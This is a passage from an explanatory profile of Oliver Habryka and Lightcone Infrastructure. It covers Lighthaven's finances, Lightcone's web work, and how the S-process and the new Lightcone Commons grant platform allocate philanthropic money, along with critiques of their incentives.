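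Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, confirmed part of this. He wrote that Good Ventures had decided to leave "this broad space", and that Open Philanthropy had therefore never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. He personally thought that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options. But he did not give reputation as the reason for the withdrawal, and he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided if it had still had the choice.

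An earlier grant complicates Habryka's account. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes a grant of $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. So Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work in 2023. It gave no reason in the document, but the split suggests that it supported LessWrong more firmly than the rest.

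### What Lightcone costs

Lighthaven's revenue covers most of its costs. Habryka expected it to need about $1 million a year in donations, but demand was higher than he had planned. In late 2024 he forecast that it would break even in 2025. Revenue exceeded his forecast, but running costs rose by about $1 million, so it did not break even.

| Lighthaven | 2024 | 2025, forecast | 2025, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
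| Running costs | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0 | $0.4M |

About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, which Lightcone hopes to get back through a charity exemption. Lightcone also expected to lose a large client, the MATS programme, which trains AI safety researchers and was moving to its own space. MATS had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million. Habryka still expected revenue to rise slightly in 2026, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client.

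For groups it knows well, Lightcone has set the price halfway between what it estimates the event will cost it and the most the organisers say they would pay before choosing another venue. On average, organisers valued the venue at twice Lightcone's cost. At that ratio, an event that costs Lightcone $100,000 to host would be worth $200,000 to its organisers and priced at $150,000. Habryka uses this ratio to argue that Lighthaven creates about a third more value than it takes in. Organisers have a reason to understate their maximum, since a lower figure reduces their bill, so the true value may be higher. But the calculation measures only what the venue is worth to its clients, not whether their events do any good.

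Lightcone also runs a few events itself. LessOnline, an annual festival for bloggers, attracted more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, the residency whose 41 writers had to publish every day that November, cost Lightcone about $50,000 overall, mainly because it could have rented the campus to someone else.

LessWrong and the other projects bring in little money, and used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from the year before, and it used about $3.1 million in donations altogether. It had less than a month's expenses in the bank when Habryka said that it needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026. He hoped to raise $3 million, and expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

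By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. In August the total was only $1,200 higher. This was just above the minimum Habryka had said Lightcone needed to stay open, but the real total may be larger, because he directed some donors to give in other ways.

### Websites for other people

In 2025 some of Lightcone's most widely read work was for other organisations. It designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. The AI Futures Project published the scenario that April with Alexander's help, and the site had about 5 million visitors that year, slightly more than LessWrong. Habryka thinks the scenario's timeline is too short and its happier ending far too optimistic, but he guesses that it did the world good by making more people take powerful AI seriously.

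He gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for its impact, while the AI Futures Project's estimate is closer to 15%. Neither side can measure this, and Habryka made his estimate in an appeal for donations. Many other groups later asked Lightcone for similar sites, which is some evidence that the design mattered. The AI Futures Project paid Lightcone about $100,000, less than the work cost in salaries.

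Lightcone also built the website and marketing materials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Habryka claims only about 7% of the credit for the book's impact. His team tried and failed to persuade the publisher to change the cover, which he considers horrible.

Lightcone also built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the US Democratic Party to moderate its positions and pay more attention to voters. The work took a week, with about three all-nighters, and Lightcone charged the market rate. *Deciding to Win* asked Habryka to make clear that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its philosophy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Alexander listed the site among Lightcone's work with the words "for some reason". Habryka agreed that it was a strange project, but he thinks humanity's future depends to an uncomfortable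 degree on how well the United States is governed.

Habryka remains chief executive, and Lightcone is now a charity in its own right. Its most recent recruitment post, *Lightcone is hiring! We build beautiful things for truth-seeking and world-saving*, describes a core team of seven generalists, the same number as in late 2024. Nearly all of them have managed each other on some project. Many regularly work 60 hours a week, and Habryka considers one all-nighter every six months a sign of a sensible workload. The post also advertised for a senior designer, another generalist and someone to help run the campus, a job that had recently included setting conference prices and unblocking a toilet during an event.

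## What has Habryka done as a grantmaker?

Habryka has spent years helping other people give away their money, often while Lightcone was short of money. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he has helped distribute more than $150 million in grants. The money went through SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. The total includes both grants he judged himself and grants other people made with his team's software. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* (2026), over $100 million went through SFF and Lightspeed, which both used that software.

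LTFF, part of EA Funds, collects donations, and its managers choose grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Habryka describes it as focused almost entirely on AI, though it will also consider community building, US voting reform and occasionally protection against engineered pandemics. His LessWrong profile lists the fund's December 2024 announcement of its first grant round of 2025, which suggests he was still working with it then. By July 2026 Caleb Parikh headed the fund, which was planning to give about $2 million through Habryka's new platform.

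### The S-process

Habryka's larger contribution is the S-process, the method SFF uses to allocate money in its grant rounds. He told Austin Chen of Manifund, a nonprofit that gives specialists their own grant budgets, that he had built it and had worked closely with SFF on it. But in his launch post for the new platform, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that his team had developed the software with Andrew Critch, who helps run SFF, and others.

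Working from the applications, each evaluator (SFF's word is "recommender") estimates how much good extra money would do at each organisation. The estimates usually fall as an organisation gets more, because the first $10,000 might allow a project to exist at all, while the hundredth $10,000 might pay for something it could do without. Together, the estimates give the evaluator's funding order, a list of who should get the first dollars, who should get the next, and so on. Evaluators have to continue the list well beyond the sum they expect to control, because they don't know how much money funders will trust them with, and other evaluators may fund their favourites before they do.

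Funders then rank the evaluators in much the same way. A funder might want the first million dollars to follow one evaluator's list and the second million to follow another's. Because the lists already exist, the software can simulate which grants any sum would fund, and this simulation is the "S" in the name. The funder moves a slider from zero to one, two or three million dollars and sees the resulting grants before deciding how much to give.

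In an invented example, evaluator A wants organisation X to have $300,000, then Y $400,000, then Z $300,000. Evaluator B wants Y to have $500,000, then Z $500,000. These targets are totals, so money from anyone counts towards them. A funder first tries $600,000 through A, then adds $400,000 through B, then considers another $100,000 through A.

| Organisation | $600,000 through A | plus $400,000 through B | plus $100,000 through A |
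|---|---|---|---|
| X | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Y | $300,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Z | $0 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

A's first $600,000 runs out when Y is still $100,000 below A's target. B's money brings Y to $500,000, and the rest of it goes to Z. When A gets another $100,000, X and Y already have as much as A wanted them to get, so the new money goes to Z.

The same example shows how an evaluator could cheat. Suppose A guesses that B will support Y and leaves Y off the list. Then A's $600,000 goes to X and Z, B's $400,000 goes to Y, and all three of A's real targets are met. This is partly why Habryka wants the funder to move last. A funder who has read A's notes can ask why A praised Y but didn't rank it, and send less money through A. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, agrees that people can game the system but thinks it would be hard to do without being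 obvious.

SFF doesn't limit the role to individual people. According to Habryka, every round has had an AI evaluator, and there is also a "mean recommender" that averages everyone's views.

### Lightspeed Grants and the break with SFF

In 2023 Lightcone ran its own round with this approach, with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* (2023) said the application would take one or two hours. Lightcone chose about five evaluators to read the applications, based on their general reasoning and on which applicants and references they knew. Every Thursday in June, it held calls where people likely to agonise over the form could fill it in. One reader could not see how the round differed from SFF, which had the same main funder and much the same method. The clearest difference was speed, since Lightspeed aimed to decide within 60 days.

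SFF, by contrast, holds its main round once a year. Between rounds, "speculation grantors" can make quick grants from their own budgets, which SFF judges afterwards. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The block finally made him decide to build an alternative.

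He also complained that SFF's small board had become averse to risk and too opinionated about which grants it would allow. By his account, it had recently decided to permanently ban anyone who appeared to advocate violence, even through a fictional character's joke. He feared that people would use such rules to get their opponents banned. Applicants had to answer questions in several places, including a form asking why they needed money quickly, even if they didn't. Chen, who had just applied, called it the most complicated application he had ever seen, but he liked that SFF lets grantees spend its money as they see fit.

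Habryka also found it "insane" that SFF wanted every evaluator to read every application. A commenter who seemed to speak for SFF replied that evaluators only had to skim or familiarise themselves with each one. Habryka had also said that applicants needed a speculation grant, but the commenter said evaluators could admit applicants without one. Habryka softened his wording on both points and removed a third claim, about how SFF used AI.

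But Mowshowitz's experience of the 2026 round supports the substance of the complaint. Even after an initial filter, the evaluators had to review more than 200 applications and go back to all of them several times. SFF expected about 30 hours of work from each evaluator. Mowshowitz consistently spent more, sometimes several times as much. He still thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though his overall opinion of SFF remained positive.

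### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons keeps the core of the S-process but drops many of SFF's rules. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know nothing about, don't have to attend meetings, and can recommend organisations that never applied. Applicants answer four questions. Habryka imported applications from LTFF and Manifund, and he plans to hold a round every three months.

Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder after a call with Habryka. They should also see a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. They can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before promising anything, and can bring their own evaluators. On top of each grant, funders pay 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform, with discounts for very large donors. Once everyone has approved the final allocation, each funder has two months to send the money.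 Habryka says he will permanently exclude anyone who misses that deadline.

When two funders support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million and wants a project to get $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to get $150,000. The first pays $75,000 of the initial $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. The rule is meant to remove donors' incentive to wait for someone else to pay for the obvious projects so that they have more left for personal favourites. Investors don't have this problem, because they want to get into a good company early.

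Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, even though his foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them, LTFF and the ARM Fund about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 together. These amounts add up to a little over $24 million, but any funder could still withdraw.

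By mid-November 2026 the platform's site reported that the first round's grants had been decided. The introduction to a later interview called the platform a "$35m/quarter" project, which is well above Habryka's forecast and more than the funders on his July list would have covered. Either the platform attracted much more money than he had expected or the figure is a goal for later rounds, so $35 million may not be the first round's result.

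Some readers worried about speed, and one calculated that applicants could wait two to five months, which is slow for a technology start-up. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027. The platform also has direct grantors, who resemble SFF's speculation grantors. If one gives a project $10,000 immediately and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of that round's award goes back into the grantor's budget.

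Chen would put even more weight on speed. A quick answer can decide whether someone leaves a job to start a project, and he thinks AI safety has plenty of money but too few people and projects to spend it on. A commenter on the interview preferred the S-process because other evaluators can object before the money goes out, whereas a single grantor with a budget can fund something that most informed people would have recognised as a mistake.

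Nathan Young (2026) raised a similar worry that November in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* In 2022, FTX's Future Fund had given many individuals money to grant to others. Young sensed that the same freewheeling style might be returning, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time.

Habryka imposes no limits on what evaluators may recommend, and no funder can veto another's grant, although Lightcone can refuse to process a payment. This is surprising from someone who closed his offices because he no longer wanted to help everything around him grow. In the same conversation he warned Chen that Chen's new start-up incubator would probably strengthen some people who make the world worse, and that those people would then resist being held to account. The warning applies to Lightcone Commons too. His answer is that people who disagree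 strongly should still be able to criticise each other's plans and share the cost of whatever they all support. Such criticism will expose some bad grants, but a determined funder can still make them.

He had also said he would not create special tracks for particular subjects, because they seemed too opinionated for neutral infrastructure, but that funders could promote their own. The organisation Ought soon did so by sponsoring an epistemics fund. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* (2026) invites applications to this fund and also enters them in the ordinary round.

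### Who should give the money away?

The platform is based on Habryka's pessimistic view of philanthropy. Rich people are usually too busy to choose grants themselves, and they can't easily tell whether the people they hire are choosing well. Unlike a company, a foundation has no customers to lose when it wastes money, so it may never find out. Habryka thinks this is why so many donors rely on relatives or old friends, whom they trust but who may be poor judges of charities.

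Habryka thinks the charity evaluator GiveWell found a better solution under Holden Karnofsky. It published its reasoning so donors could check it, and it committed to finding the most cost-effective grants. Habryka believes this helped Moskovitz trust the same people with much larger sums at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He thinks Coefficient Giving has largely abandoned that approach. He says that it publishes few explanations outsiders can check, and that its staff now describe much of its giving as a way to protect its funders' reputations or to be better placed to direct future money. Habryka has a personal stake in this argument, since he believes Lightcone lost its own funding because of concern for reputation.

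He is also doubtful about full-time grantmakers in general, because they stop doing the kind of work they judge. He thinks Coefficient Giving used to avoid the worst of this because many of its staff were also researchers who published their ideas. He told Chen that nobody there still wrote the kind of blog that Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith used to write. A commenter suggested one, *Defenses in Depth*, which Habryka had not come across and was pleased to see.

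A commenter on the same interview objected more bluntly that almost all grantmakers who aren't professionals are bad at crucial parts of the job. The commenter thought most of the part-time grantors at places like Manifund were substantially worse than the standard professionals, and that it was hard to tell which ones were good. Habryka largely agreed about beginners, whom he called terrible. He said the best grantmakers have spent at least 100 hours on grantmaking but also do something difficult outside it, and ideally have founded a successful organisation.

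That description fits Habryka himself fairly well. It also makes his position more moderate than it first sounds. He expects Lightcone Commons to include some professionals, and Parikh, who heads LTFF and manages the ARM Fund, was among the first evaluators. Another commenter, who works on reproductive genetics, said the field needed more specialised grantmaking, and Habryka replied that he had been thinking only of AI safety.

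Habryka criticized Longview, which advises wealthy donors, most harshly. Chen thought most Anthropic employees with money to give were planning to use it. Habryka said it relied on winning donors' trust and often chose grants that were easy to explain, which could remove 99% of the impact. He called the enthusiasm for it partly "a con" because he thinks many effective altruists recommend Longview only out of fear that the money would otherwise never reach charity. He predicted that many Anthropic employees would feel burned within a year or two.

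A commenter who knows some of Longview's AI grantmakers disagreed, describing them as nerds who cared far more about finding good grants than about manipulating donors. The commenter said donors who asked could get the grantmakers' real opinions about the best opportunities, but conceded that Longview doesn't publish its grants and sometimes aims at something other than the best ones. For example, one very small fund favours grants that are easy to explain. Chen asked how he was supposed to know whether the grants were good if they weren't published. Habryka has not shown that Longview's advice is bad, but Longview's defenders are asking for the kind of personal trust that he objects to.

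### Funding one's own side

Habryka's position is also awkward. SFF was Lightcone's last big institutional funder after the other two were gone, and Lightcone had helped build SFF's software. Tallinn has been the main donor to SFF, the main funder of Lightspeed, the lender for Lighthaven's mortgage and the largest named funder of Lightcone Commons. Habryka has shown some independence by criticising SFF in public, but he did so while setting up a rival to it.

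At Lightcone Commons, Habryka is an evaluator and selects the other evaluators, except those whom funders bring. His staff give each application one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A commenter asked whether this would steer money towards what Lightcone's staff happen to like. It could, if evaluators who are short of time look mainly at the applications with the most stars.

Several other evaluators also work for organisations that depend on grants, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are both from MIRI. The launch post contains no rule about evaluators ranking their own employers. The main protection is that funders and other evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order by default, so they would notice if Habryka put Lightcone at the top of his. That should work with a funder who spends the ten hours Habryka recommends on getting to know unfamiliar evaluators, but it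 is weaker with one who trusts an evaluator by reputation. An explicit rule would be easy to add.

The fees raise a different problem, because Lightcone and the evaluators both earn more when more money moves, whether or not the grants are good. When Habryka explained to Chen why donors struggle to trust advisers, he gave the example of someone who might extract 5% of their money, which is also what his platform's standard fees add up to. But the fees are public, and Lightcone's share also pays for checks on recipients, contracts and payments.

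A reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered why anyone should rely on a funding platform whose parent organisation always seemed close to bankruptcy. Shortly before the launch, Habryka had told Chen that Lightcone was finally stable enough to hire, perhaps three people that year. The platform's fees could make Lightcone more stable. Four rounds a year at $20 million each would bring in up to $2.4 million in fees, before discounts and running costs. That is more than the $2 million in donations Habryka had said Lightcone needed to carry on as before in 2026.
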